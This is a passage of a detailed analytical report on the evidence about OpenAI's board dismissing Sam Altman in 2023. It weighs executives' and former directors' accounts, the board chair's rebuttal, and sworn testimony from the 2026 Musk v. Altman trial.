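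The 2024 forum post about Toner's interview concluded that either Toner or Murati wasn't being candid, unless Toner had meant some other executive. But both may have been telling the truth. Murati could have thought Altman was a poor leader, and told the directors so, without wanting them to dismiss him overnight with no explanation. Still, if Sutskever is right about their long discussions, she must have had some idea of what her screenshots might be used for.

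She had reasons to slant her account both times. In March 2024 she worked for Altman, and after leaving that September she co-founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. She wrote the 2022 list before either motive arose, so it shows that she didn't invent her complaints about his management after leaving. It can't confirm the GPT-4 Turbo incident, which happened later.

She also testified that the problems continued after Altman returned. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) summarizes her testimony as saying that he put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear. If her account is accurate, the executives who told Toner that he wouldn't change were right, at least about his management.

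### How much of the memo did Sutskever know first-hand?

Sutskever testified that "most or all" of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked him how he knew about each of a number of the complaints.

| Complaint in the memo | How Sutskever knew | Whom he could have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misstated the legal department's view on GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, with screenshots | Kwon; he didn't ask him |
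| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behavior | Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer | Lightcap; he didn't ask him |
| Altman subtly retaliated after Murati gave him feedback | Screenshots from Murati, including her review of Altman | Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two; he didn't ask her |
| Altman set Murati and Daniela Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, against each other | Murati | Amodei; Eddy didn't ask whether he had |
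| Altman neither accepted nor rejected Dario Amodei's demands to run all research and have Brockman fired | He was involved in the dispute, but didn't know the exact demands | Amodei; Eddy didn't ask whether he had |
| Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience | Pachocki; Eddy didn't ask whether he had |

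Eddy chose which complaints to ask about, and as OpenAI's lawyer she had reason to pick the ones Sutskever knew only second-hand, so the rest of the memo may be better supported. But Sutskever testified, "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me." When Eddy asked why he hadn't checked it with the people concerned, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

The story that Y Combinator had fired Altman shows the danger of relying on secondhand accounts. Lightcap told Murati, who told Sutskever, who told the directors, so the claim had passed through at least three people by the time they read it. Paul Graham, who was involved in the events, later denied it.

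Sutskever's two more direct examples aren't strong evidence of lying either. He criticized Altman for failing to give Dario Amodei a clear answer, which is indecision. The conflicting messages to Sutskever and Pachocki are closer to the charge, but Altman could have told them different things because he had changed his mind or didn't want to disappoint either of them. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had perceived this as lying, Sutskever's lawyer objected and he didn't answer.

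Sutskever hasn't withdrawn the memo's conclusions. Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo incident. He said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". At the time, he thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a safety review for the model, but he now realized that he hadn't known.

Murati and Sutskever were therefore not independent witnesses to most of the incidents. If Murati was wrong about something, Sutskever would usually have repeated the mistake, so the directors couldn't treat his memo as a second source for anything she had already told them. He did add his own judgment of Altman, formed over years of working with him, and that judgment deserves some weight.

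### Did the directors check the complaints?

The directors did some checking. They asked Sutskever for documents instead of relying on his word, and individual directors spoke to Murati, the source of most of those documents. McCauley testified that they had seen screenshots about the GPT-4 Turbo incident. Before this complaint reached the board, Murati had tested it by comparing Altman's statement with Kwon's.

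There is little sign that the directors contacted the colleagues Sutskever had named. He had suggested in the memo that they might talk to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and he had listed Peter Welinder as a witness. He testified that he didn't know whether anyone had followed up on the first two names, and that to his knowledge nobody on the board had spoken to Welinder. He couldn't recall the directors even discussing whether to approach the people he had named.

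He didn't know of any call, but the independent directors might have made one without telling him. WilmerHale's finding that the board acted without a full inquiry makes that less likely.

The directors also did not ask Altman for his side, because they feared he would block the vote. Only he could have told them what he thought Kwon had said about GPT-4 Turbo. He might have produced a message from Kwon that explained the confusion, or given an answer that Kwon could immediately contradict.

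The directors could have checked some complaints without arousing much suspicion. Overseeing safety was part of their job, so a director could have asked Kwon whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, and why. Asking Yoon about retaliation, or Lightcap about Y Combinator, would have been far more likely to reveal their plan.

Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience "in board matters". He said second-hand knowledge could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation". That is a sensible standard, but he had not followed it when he recommended dismissing Altman.

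### Why complaints from colleagues mattered to the board

Most of what Murati described happened between Altman and his executives, so even if it is all true, it doesn't directly show that he misled the directors.

The directors still had good reasons to care. The first is that a board gets some of its information from executives. Suppose the woman with the house abroad learns that her builder told his electrician that the council had waived an inspection, when it hadn't. The builder told her nothing false, but if she had phoned the electrician to ask about the inspection, he would honestly have told her that none was needed. The same could have happened at OpenAI if Murati had believed Altman about GPT-4 Turbo and a director had asked her about the model.

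The incident also made Altman's false claim about the three GPT-4 approvals harder to attribute to bad luck, but the directors couldn't tell from it whether he had been careless or dishonest.

Murati's general complaint that Altman told different people opposite things also resembled what the directors believed he had just done over Toner's seat. In October 2023 the executives and the directors were comparing their accounts for the first time, so they could notice such contradictions.

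Sutskever was both chief scientist and a director, which further blurs the distinction between misleading colleagues and misleading the board. Altman gave him and Pachocki conflicting accounts of how the company would be run, and if this misled Sutskever, it misled a board member as well as a colleague. Sutskever had no reason to disregard what he had heard at work when deciding, as a director, whether he could trust Altman.

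Still, not every complaint from inside the company should count as evidence about the board. The forum writer guessed that at almost any large American company, a journalist could find at least five employees willing to say anonymously that the chief executive was manipulative or had created a toxic culture. He would therefore ignore general claims like these and take seriously only specific allegations backed by evidence, or testimony from credible people who gave their names.

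When he wrote that in 2024, the best example he could find was a post by Geoffrey Irving, who had worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years. Irving wrote that Altman had always been nice to him but had lied to him "on various occasions". Murati has since testified under oath about a specific false statement and whom she asked about it, which meets the forum writer's standard. "Toxic atmosphere" and "psychological abuse" don't meet it, because Toner reported the words without describing the conduct behind them. A board should worry when two of its most senior executives talk like that about their boss, but the directors couldn't tell from those phrases whether Altman had been honest with them.

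## Does the board chair's rebuttal answer the former directors?

Bret Taylor replied to the former directors twice in May 2024, in a statement to The TED AI Show on 28 May and in an Economist article with Larry Summers two days later. Taylor and Summers gave good reasons for keeping Altman as chief executive, and they were right that the old board hadn't dismissed him over fears that OpenAI's products were unsafe. But they offered little more than a general denial of Toner's accusation that Altman had withheld information from the board and lied to it.

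### The two replies

The TED AI Show sent Altman its transcript only a couple of hours before it finished the episode, and the host read Taylor's reply at the end. Taylor was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He said an independent committee of the board had worked with WilmerHale on an extensive review, which concluded that the old board's decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security", the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances, or what it told investors, customers and partners. He added that over 95 percent of employees, "including senior leadership", had asked for Altman's return and the old board's resignation, and that OpenAI wanted to move forward.

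This became the company's standard answer. When the business news site PYMNTS asked for comment, OpenAI pointed it to the same statement.

In The Economist, Taylor and Summers wrote that they did "not accept the claims made by Ms Toner and Ms McCauley" about events at OpenAI. They said both women had given the review "ample input", which the committee had carefully considered. They also wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues", as Reuters reported, and a good colleague to his management team. They regretted that Toner was going back over matters that WilmerHale had thoroughly examined.

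Part of the article was about OpenAI's plans. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024), Taylor and Summers mentioned the voluntary safety commitments OpenAI had made to the White House and a new safety committee, which OpenAI had announced on the day of the podcast. Both are relevant to Toner and McCauley's case for regulation, but have no bearing on what Altman told his directors before November 2023.

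Taylor and Summers did discuss one of Toner's four examples, the launch of ChatGPT, saying that it was a research project built on an existing model. Business Insider and The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* both report this answer. Neither mentions a reply about the OpenAI Startup Fund, the safety approvals or Toner's seat on the board. "Rejects" would therefore be more accurate than "refutes" in The Decoder's headline, because refuting a claim means showing that it is false.

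### Motive, obligation and truth

It is easy to run together three questions about the dismissal:

- Why did the directors dismiss Altman?
- Was his conduct so bad that they had to?
- Did he do what they say he did?

These questions concern motive, obligation and truth, and answering one doesn't settle the others. The woman with the damp cellar may have dismissed her builder because she no longer trusted him, and a lawyer may tell her that she could have kept him on, but she still won't know whether he saw the damp and hid it from her.

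According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, and his conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary does not include a finding on whether Altman had been candid with the board. Taylor and Summers had heard WilmerHale's conclusions, so they could have supplied one in May, but they again quoted the finding on why the directors had acted.

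WilmerHale's lawyers may have found no lies, or they may have found some and thought them forgivable. Many people would expect a board to dismiss a chief executive who had lied to it, but a board can keep such a person.

### The finding about safety

None of Toner's examples fits easily among the concerns that WilmerHale ruled out. Her complaint about ChatGPT was that the board hadn't heard about it, not that it was dangerous or released too soon. Her Startup Fund example concerned Altman's interests, not OpenAI's finances. Her story about her own board seat concerned what Altman told other directors.

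The example about safety processes comes closest to a concern about safety itself, but Toner complained that the directors couldn't tell how well the processes were working, because Altman had given them inaccurate information. A board could dismiss a chief executive for that without believing that the company's products were unsafe.

Toner had also ruled out one of the listed motives herself. In her post on leaving the board, quoted by Fortune (2023), she denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI down. Taylor cited the review's finding on the pace of development against her, but she had said the same thing before the review began.

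Taylor also left out what the summary said did cause the dismissal, "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust", which comes right after the list of what did not. In March he had told reporters it was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", according to OODA Loop. Had he repeated that on the podcast, listeners would have heard OpenAI's chair agree with Toner about why the board acted. Instead, they heard only what had not caused the dismissal, right after an interview in which Toner had given other reasons for it.

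The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this objection to the Economist article in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, arguing that Taylor and Summers were attacking a straw man. The old board had said that Altman was not candid, and had never said that an immediate danger forced it to act. Marcus noted that the word "candor" does not appear in the article, which mentions trustworthiness only in relation to software. He allowed that the misdirection might have been accidental.

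Marcus is right about what the directors had said. But he goes too far in arguing that, because OpenAI never said the loss of trust was purely in the board's imagination, Altman must have been at least partly to blame. A new board would hardly insult its predecessors that way in public, even if it believed the charge.

The reply affected how people understood the dispute. Reuters reported that the board had pushed back on former members' allegations that safety concerns "necessitated" the dismissal. But the word "necessitated" came from Taylor and Summers. Toner and McCauley had alleged that Altman's behavior undermined the board's oversight, including its oversight of safety protocols.

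#### A stronger claim than the published finding

Taylor and Summers wrote that the review "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr Altman's replacement". They supported this by quoting the finding that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security".

The quotation doesn't establish the claim. WilmerHale's finding is about why the directors acted, whereas Taylor and Summers addressed whether any safety concern had made it necessary to act. If an inquiry confirmed that a school had dismissed a bus driver for being rude to parents, that wouldn't show that the bus's brakes were sound. "Any kind of AI safety concern" is also broader than "product safety or security", since it could cover a worry that the board wasn't getting accurate reports about safety reviews.

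The rebuttal would have been stronger if it had relied on a different finding, that nothing in Altman's conduct obliged the board to remove him. That would include his conduct on safety, provided WilmerHale examined the safety incidents and judged them correctly. But it would only have shown that the directors had a choice, which Toner and McCauley had never denied. They wrote that they stood by their decision.

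#### The case for Taylor

Taylor still had good reason to talk about safety. Toner and McCauley had mentioned "safety protocols" in the op-ed, cited the departure of safety-minded staff as a bad sign, and used the episode to argue for regulating AI. A reader could easily have concluded that the board had dismissed Altman for being reckless. Lostri and colleagues had reached roughly that conclusion in 2023 with much less information. As chair of a company that builds powerful AI, Taylor would naturally want to correct that impression, even if neither woman had intended to create it.

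The decision has since come to look more closely connected with safety. Of the six matters that McCauley later agreed had counted against Altman, three concerned safety reviews: the GPT-4 approvals, the test in India and the alleged exemption for GPT-4 Turbo. It is therefore fair to question the finding that the decision "did not arise out of" concerns about safety. Either the finding was too sweeping, or the directors now stress safety more than they did at the time.

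A third possibility fits the evidence better. In all three cases the directors complained that Altman had given people false or incomplete information, and safety reviews happened to be the subject. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Ronan Farrow likewise describes the allegation as one of deceiving directors and executives about safety testing requirements. Marcus thought the link between candor and safety was obvious, because a board that can't trust its chief executive can't count on learning about a danger in time. On this reading, WilmerHale was right about the motive, and Toner and McCauley were right that safety oversight had suffered.

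Taylor and Summers also knew far more than their critics. WilmerHale had interviewed Toner and McCauley and read documents that the public has never seen. Taylor and Summers pointed out that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Toner and McCauley agreed under great pressure, but the request still makes it harder to dismiss Taylor and Summers as Altman's men. If two experienced outsiders heard Toner's whole case and were not persuaded, their judgment deserves some weight.

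How much the rebuttal should count depends on what Taylor and Summers concluded about the incidents, which they didn't explain. "We do not accept the claims" could mean that the incidents never happened, that they happened but had innocent explanations, or that they happened and didn't matter. Taylor and Summers evidently meant that the ChatGPT incident didn't matter much, since they defended the launch without claiming that the board had known about it. Readers can only guess which they meant about Toner's seat.

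Taylor and Summers may have had a legal reason for being vague. A company that reveals some of its lawyers' conclusions risks having to hand over the rest, and Musk was already suing OpenAI. But attorney-client privilege protects what lawyers and their clients tell each other, not the underlying facts. They could have said how many GPT-4 enhancements the joint safety board had approved, or when Altman first told the directors who owned the Startup Fund, without mentioning WilmerHale.

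### The support of 95 percent of employees

Taylor's figure is accurate, and it was an excellent reason to keep Altman, because a board can hardly remove a chief executive if nearly everyone will leave as a result, whatever he told the directors. But few employees could know what he had told them. The "senior leadership" who signed the staff letter included Murati and Sutskever, who had themselves complained to the directors about his honesty, so an employee could evidently sign without believing that Altman had been candid.

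Toner said on the podcast that there had been "a lot of misreporting" about employees' support for Altman. She thought they supported him because they had faced a false choice, some had money at stake, and others were afraid.

#### A false choice

Toner said employees had been led to believe they had only two options: Altman would return immediately, "with no accountability" and with a board he had picked, or the company would collapse. She pointed out that the eventual settlement matched neither option.

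Toner is right about the settlement. Altman came back without a board seat and accepted an investigation, and D'Angelo remained a director. But nobody at OpenAI could have known on the Monday that such a deal was possible. The directors had just refused to reinstate Altman and had appointed a second interim chief executive, while Microsoft was offering jobs to anyone who left. For those two or three days, partly because of her own board's actions, the choice was more real than Toner suggests.

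The letter doesn't quite match her description either. The signatories had asked for new independent directors, not a board of Altman's choosing, though they clearly expected the new directors to be friendlier to him. The fear of collapse was genuine. Sutskever later testified that it was why he changed sides.

#### The share sale

Toner mentioned the planned share sale alongside kinder motives, such as employees' love for their teams, so she didn't dismiss the whole revolt as greed.

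The sale went ahead after Altman's return, according to a comment on the forum post *An OA update*. That supports her claim that real money was at stake, but it doesn't show how many people signed because of the money. An employee might have wanted a large payment and also sincerely thought that Altman was the best person to run the company. It would help to know whether employees with few or no shares signed less often than the rest, but with 97 percent signing, the difference can't have been large.

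#### Fear of retaliation

Toner thought the press had badly underreported how frightened people were of opposing Altman. She said employees had seen him retaliate against critics, and that when colleagues began calling for his return, those who'd had "terrible experiences" with him found it very hard to object because he might stay in power and make their lives miserable.

Some evidence supports this. Murati complained of subtle retaliation after she gave Altman feedback, and Sutskever passed her complaint to the directors with screenshots. OpenAI's exit agreements also gave people a financial reason not to criticize the company after they left. Direct evidence is harder to get, because it would have to come from people admitting that they signed something they didn't believe.

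PYMNTS reported more than 500 signatures on 20 November, and the total reached 747 by the end of that day. Nearly 250 people therefore signed after most of their colleagues had. By then, anyone who held out would soon be in a small group that Altman could identify if he returned, so some of the later signatures may well reflect caution more than enthusiasm.

But the first 500 signatories made up about two-thirds of the company, so Altman would still have had a clear majority even if every later signature came from fear, which is very unlikely. Fear may explain why so few people dissented, so Toner's account weakens Taylor's figure. But it doesn't refute the figure, because it doesn't explain why so many people supported Altman so quickly.

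### Six months of good conduct

Taylor and Summers could speak with most authority about how Altman had treated them, but Toner's complaint was about how he had treated the board before either man joined.

If Altman was open with the new board, that makes it a little more likely that he had been open with the old one, since people's conduct is usually fairly consistent over time. But he had unusually strong reasons to be careful with the new board, and most evasive chief executives would also have been forthcoming in his position. His previous board had just dismissed him for a lack of candor, and WilmerHale spent the first half of those six months investigating him.

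A new board's good impression of a chief executive should change an observer's mind only a little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to have been evasive or honest in the past. She also thinks an honest chief executive would impress a new board 95 percent of the time in these circumstances, and an evasive one 80 percent of the time. On learning that the new board is impressed, she should lower her estimate that he was evasive from 50 percent to about 46 percent.

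Six months is also a short time to discover that someone is withholding information. Toner was on the board for about two years before she and her colleagues concluded that they couldn't believe Altman. Even after one of them noticed something odd about the Startup Fund, they took months to learn who owned it. Taylor and Summers could only judge the issues they knew about when they found him forthcoming "on all relevant issues", and the old board might honestly have said much the same in mid-2022.

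In some ways, though, the new directors were better placed than Toner and McCauley had been to notice if Altman was careless with the truth. They had been in almost daily contact with the company, not just with him, so they could compare his account with other people's. They also joined the board knowing what its previous members had accused him of.

The rebuttal would have been more persuasive if it had given a specific example instead of a general impression. Earlier that May, the public learned that OpenAI's exit agreements let the company threaten departing employees with the loss of their shares. If Altman had told the new board about those terms before journalists discovered them, that would have been an example of the openness the old board said it never got.

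Taylor and Summers also answered the charge of a "toxic culture of lying" by saying that Altman was "consistently collegial" with his managers. But Murati, one of those managers and still chief technology officer at the time, later testified that the problems with Altman had continued after his return. Taylor and Summers may not have seen them. Directors mostly meet executives in formal settings or with the chief executive present, and the two executives who confided in the old board had taken a long time to do so.

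Altman may also have changed. Farrow told WNYC Studios that Altman describes his past difficulties as those of a people pleaser and says he has changed over time. If he has, Toner and Taylor could both be describing him accurately, and the dismissal may have made him more careful with his next board. His good conduct in 2024 would then somewhat reassure anyone worried about OpenAI's future, but it would not rebut the charges about 2022 and 2023.

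### Had the review settled the matter?

Taylor's complaint that Toner "continues to revisit these issues" was a little unfair. Toner had kept the details to herself during WilmerHale's investigation, and she and McCauley were now describing most of them in their own names for the first time.

OpenAI's board considered the question of who should run the company settled. A chair can sensibly want his colleagues to stop arguing about the past, especially when the argument might unsettle employees and investors. That explains why Taylor would rather not discuss the charges, but it gives other people no reason to think they are false.

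Outsiders also can't treat the charges as settled just because WilmerHale examined them, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the lawyers concluded about each one. The Decoder noted that Toner complained, among other things, that the full results remained unpublished. Taylor and Summers responded by citing the review again and described commissioning it as "the first step we took" on joining the board. By Farrow's account, the outgoing directors had insisted on an inquiry before they would leave, so they had a better claim than most people to hear its findings.

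Fewer people at OpenAI can now speak about WilmerHale's results from direct knowledge. Summers left the board in November 2025, as Metz (2025) reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*. His departure had nothing to do with Altman. But he and Taylor are the only directors who everyone agrees received WilmerHale's briefings, and there was no written report.

Altman has since questioned WilmerHale's finding, which Taylor relied on, that the November statement gave the board's reasons accurately. When Musk's lawyer pressed him in May 2026 about the board's charge that he was not "consistently candid", he replied, "I do have doubts that was the full reason," according to Daily Journal. He also addressed the charge more directly than Taylor and Summers had. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported his testimony that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust"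 but that he was "not trying to deceive the board".

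## What did the former directors say under oath, and how did Altman answer?

Under oath, Toner and McCauley repeated most of what they had said in 2024 and described several incidents the public hadn't heard about. Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board, and he blamed the trouble on misunderstandings. The jury did not have to decide whose account to believe.

### How the firing became evidence in Musk's case

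Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and wasn't suing over Altman's dismissal. According to Fortune (2026), his two main claims by the time of the trial were that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust, meaning they had betrayed the purpose of his donations to the charity, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves.

Musk's lawyers nevertheless spent a lot of time on the events of November 2023, because if the nonprofit's directors couldn't trust what the chief executive told them, the charity was hardly in control of the business. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership, which the old board had already tried to do.

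The testimony also hurt Altman's credibility as a witness. Much of the case was about what OpenAI's founders had said to each other years earlier, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said it came down to "who the jurors are going to believe" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026).

Timing probably mattered too. Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, noted that Musk said he became convinced that week that he'd been swindled. OpenAI was arguing that he had sued too late, but the law sometimes allows more time to sue when a person is late to discover a wrong.

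Lopatto thought much of this testimony was beside the point. While McCauley's video was playing, she wrote that it had no bearing on Musk's donations or on any promises to him, and that Musk seemed mainly to want to remind the world that Altman was untrustworthy. That seems fair as a comment on the lawsuit, but the lawsuit also made the people involved answer questions about the dismissal under oath for the first time.

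A collection of trial exhibits on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and AI models, lists the November statement and the employees' letter as exhibits for OpenAI's defense.

### What Toner and McCauley testified

Lawyers questioned Toner and McCauley in 2025. The court unsealed parts of their depositions in early January 2026, along with thousands of pages of other evidence, according to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026). The jury watched video of Toner's testimony on 6 and 7 May and of McCauley's on 7 May.

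Toner said there had been "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal. The directors had discussed among themselves "a pattern of behavior", which she said "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes both remarks. Her account is close to the board's November 2023 announcement, and Sutskever testified that the directors had chosen the words "not consistently candid" carefully.

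Toner repeated that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, where she saw screenshots, and then went a little further than she had on the podcast. According to Robertson and colleagues, she said such experiences led her to believe that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". She was inferring his motives from something he failed to do, so this is weaker evidence than her account of the omission itself.

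She also described how rough OpenAI's safety work was at the time. Making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", she said, and the methods of the company's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. This helps Altman's case slightly, because he could more easily have been honestly confused about what the board had approved if its methods were slapdash. But those methods also gave the directors more reason to want an accurate answer.

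McCauley testified that the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman. She said that he resisted oversight and lied, and that senior leaders had brought the board their own worries about him. She also traced "repeated crisis events" to his behavior. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she seemed nervous and spoke haltingly at times.

McCauley's most quoted remark was that employees were copying Altman's dishonesty, so that OpenAI had "a culture of lying". The Verge's live coverage left out the phrase "as was being reported to me", which appears in the transcript Heath published. The phrase shows that McCauley was telling the court what executives had told her. As an outside director, she could hardly have observed the culture herself.

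### Incidents that were not public in 2024

#### The promised talk with D'Angelo

In April 2023, Altman suggested that D'Angelo should leave the board. Brockman gave a different reason from Altman's, saying that communication inside the company was difficult because D'Angelo was both a customer and a director. Toner testified that she then spoke to Altman by phone and persuaded him that the obvious next step was to discuss the problem with D'Angelo. Altman said he would.

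Toner later learned that he hadn't. Either the two men never talked about it, or Altman said only that he didn't like Poe, D'Angelo's chatbot service, using models from Anthropic, a competitor. If she is right, Altman gave a fellow director an assurance he didn't act on, though he may have meant it at the time. Toner's evidence on this point is partly second-hand, and D'Angelo, who would know whether the conversation took place, has not spoken publicly about it.

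#### How the board learned about the Startup Fund

Toner also explained how the directors found out who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Some founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund was structured and whether it was fair to OpenAI's other investors, since the company was contributing engineers' time to businesses the fund had backed. D'Angelo emailed the board and Altman to ask. In the exchange that followed, the directors learned that Altman owned the fund.

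Altman's ownership came out because outsiders asked a director questions, and he then asked questions of his own. Toner's account is more specific than her podcast version and agrees with Hagey's, in which one director discovered the problem by chance.

Toner testified that Altman had "a financial stake in the fund", although he says he never received any money from it. At the trial, Altman added to his tax explanation that he was the only executive without OpenAI shares, and that putting the fund in another executive's name would have had bad tax consequences. He could have told the directors this when he set up the fund.

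#### A campaign donation to a possible director

While former congressman Will Hurd was in talks to rejoin the board, Altman suggested making him a campaign contribution. Toner recalled the amount as several hundred thousand dollars and believed the money would have been Altman's own. She, McCauley and D'Angelo all told Altman it seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea.

Toner called the suggestion a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". Her complaint is reasonable, because a director who has just received a large sum from the chief executive is badly placed to supervise him. But Altman told the directors what he had in mind and gave way when they objected, as a chief executive should, so the episode isn't an example of poor candor. The employees later suggested Hurd as one of two new directors in their letter of November 2023.

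#### The search for a safety expert

The board had considered adding one of several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner agreed that Altman had been "dragging his feet" and had contributed to the deadlock. As she remembered it, the candidates he proposed instead mostly came from commercial startups. This, too, has more to do with resisting oversight than with honesty, since a chief executive may openly prefer directors with business experience.

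#### Another director's memory of the ChatGPT launch

Shivon Zilis, who sat on OpenAI's board until early 2023, testified in person that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" that the company had launched ChatGPT without any communication with the directors. She said this was the first concern about Altman she raised internally.

If that's right, Altman knew soon after the launch that his directors expected to hear about such things in advance. That would weaken the defense that they had never made their expectations clear, at least for anything he didn't tell them afterwards. It also fits poorly with his 2024 statement that he had talked a lot with the board about a release plan.

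However, Zilis is not a neutral witness. She is the mother of several of Musk's children, Musk's lawyers represented her, and her answers in court sometimes differed from those in her deposition. On the day the board dismissed Altman, she sent him a kind message saying she had no idea what was going on.

### What the questioning brought out against the directors

Toner and McCauley were describing their own experience as directors, so OpenAI's lawyers could do little to show that the incidents hadn't happened. The lawyers focused their questions on how the board had reached its decision, and in response Toner conceded that the directors had never heard Altman's side.

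She also confirmed that, in the five days after the dismissal, the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and making Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. According to Robertson and colleagues, she said that all of the board's options were difficult and that this one deserved some thought.

The board discussed the merger with Anthropic after dismissing Altman, when most of the staff were threatening to leave, so the discussion is poor evidence that Toner had wanted him gone for Anthropic's sake. It does suggest that the directors had no settled plan for what would happen next. Many jurors may still have been startled that Toner considered the merger, because only a month before the dismissal Altman had objected to her paper, which seemed to favor Anthropic.

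Nadella gave similar testimony on 11 May. He said that dismissing a chief executive was a big step and that he came to see the board as "amateur city" when he couldn't get any details about the reason. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested to him that the November statement was a "pretty definitive" explanation. Lopatto, who remembered the speculation that followed the statement, didn't think it was definitive at all.

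All of this is relevant to whether the directors were competent, and some of it to whether they treated Altman fairly. A board that never asked him for an explanation is more likely to have mistaken an innocent error for a lie. But if his statement about the GPT-4 approvals was false, the lack of a proper inquiry doesn't change that.

### How the sworn account compares with the public one

| Subject | In public, May 2024 | Under oath |
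|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissal | Toner: years of withholding and misrepresenting information, and "in some cases outright lying" | Toner: a pattern concerning honesty, candor and resistance to oversight |
| ChatGPT | The board learned of the launch from Twitter | The same, and Toner wasn't surprised |
| Startup Fund | Altman didn't tell the board he owned it | The same, with an account of how D'Angelo's questions exposed it |
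| Safety processes | Inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" | McCauley confirmed the incidents involving the GPT-4 approvals and the test in India |
| Toner's board seat | Altman lied to other directors | McCauley agreed that he had misrepresented her view |
| Culture of lying | Unnamed senior leaders had complained of it | McCauley described it, on the basis of what people had reported to her |
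| "Psychological abuse" | Executives had used the phrase | Absent from the extracts that Heath published |

The two accounts agree on all the main points. The charge about safety processes improved the most, as Toner had made it on the podcast without giving any details.

Toner had spoken of "outright lying" on the podcast, but in the testimony that reporters quoted she used the milder phrase "honesty and candor". McCauley had attributed the word "lying" to unnamed executives in the op-ed, but in her testimony she spoke of a "pattern of lying" herself. These changes don't show much, because lawyers and reporters chose which parts of the long depositions the public would see.

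The witnesses didn't rank the incidents in the same way, either. After hearing the testimony, Lopatto thought the Startup Fund had been the main reason for the dismissal. But the fund isn't among the six matters that McCauley confirmed, and Toner denied that there was any main reason. The disagreement is consistent with four people reaching the same decision for somewhat different reasons. It also makes it harder to say which incident would have to be disproved for the case against Altman to fail.

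### What the oath adds

A witness who knowingly lies under oath commits a crime, and the other side's lawyers can question her and confront her with documents. Toner faced neither risk when she spoke on a podcast. She and McCauley also knew that Altman, Murati, Sutskever and Brockman were giving evidence about the same events, so inventing an incident would have been dangerous. It is therefore very unlikely that they made any of this up.

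An oath does much less to correct an honest mistake. Both women were recalling events from two or three years earlier, and McCauley, describing the search for new directors, said she would "try to recall this exactly as possible". The oath also could not give either of them first-hand knowledge of what happened between Altman and his executives, or of what he was thinking when he spoke to the board.

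McCauley's list of six incidents is the closest thing to a complete statement of the board's reasons, but the wording is mostly the lawyer's. The lawyer described each incident, using words such as "misrepresentation", and McCauley usually answered "Yes". Her longer answers were milder. Asked about Altman's "foot-dragging" over a safety expert, she said that the failure of the process to produce any new independent directors had "exacerbated our concerns", but she didn't say whose fault it was.

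And Altman took the same oath.

### Altman's testimony

Altman testified for about four hours on 12 May, compared with Musk's three days. Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) describes him as jittery at first and then fairly calm.

Molo began his cross-examination by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman replied that he believed so. Molo then asked whether he had misled people in business, and Altman said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Molo objected that this wasn't what he had asked and repeated the question. Altman answered, "I do not think so," Hairsine reported for the German broadcaster DW.

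Molo named four witnesses who had testified that Altman had lied to or misled them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Altman said he wasn't aware of their testimony but didn't agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). It's a little surprising that he was unaware, because parts of all four depositions had been public since January and he was a defendant in the case.

Altman wouldn't concede that the board had fired him for lying. He said "I feel badly for the misunderstandings" and called his removal an "incredible betrayal", ABC7 News reported.

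Altman's denial that he was trying to deceive the board concerns only his intentions. If it's true, he didn't lie to the directors or deliberately mislead them, but he could still have failed to tell them things they needed to know, for example because he forgot. So he answered the most serious version of the charge, but not the mildest. By regretting "misunderstandings", he more or less accepted that the directors had sometimes been left with the wrong idea.

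Ortutay and O'Brien, The Mendocino Voice and Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) report no cross-examination questions that took Altman through the incidents one at a time, such as what he thought the safety board had approved or what McCauley had said to him about Toner. Such questions might have made him more convincing, or less. Molo instead read out a long list of people who had called Altman dishonest, until the judge told him to move on. This may have impressed the jury, but the accusation was general enough for Altman to answer with a general denial, and he did.

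#### The indirect stake in OpenAI

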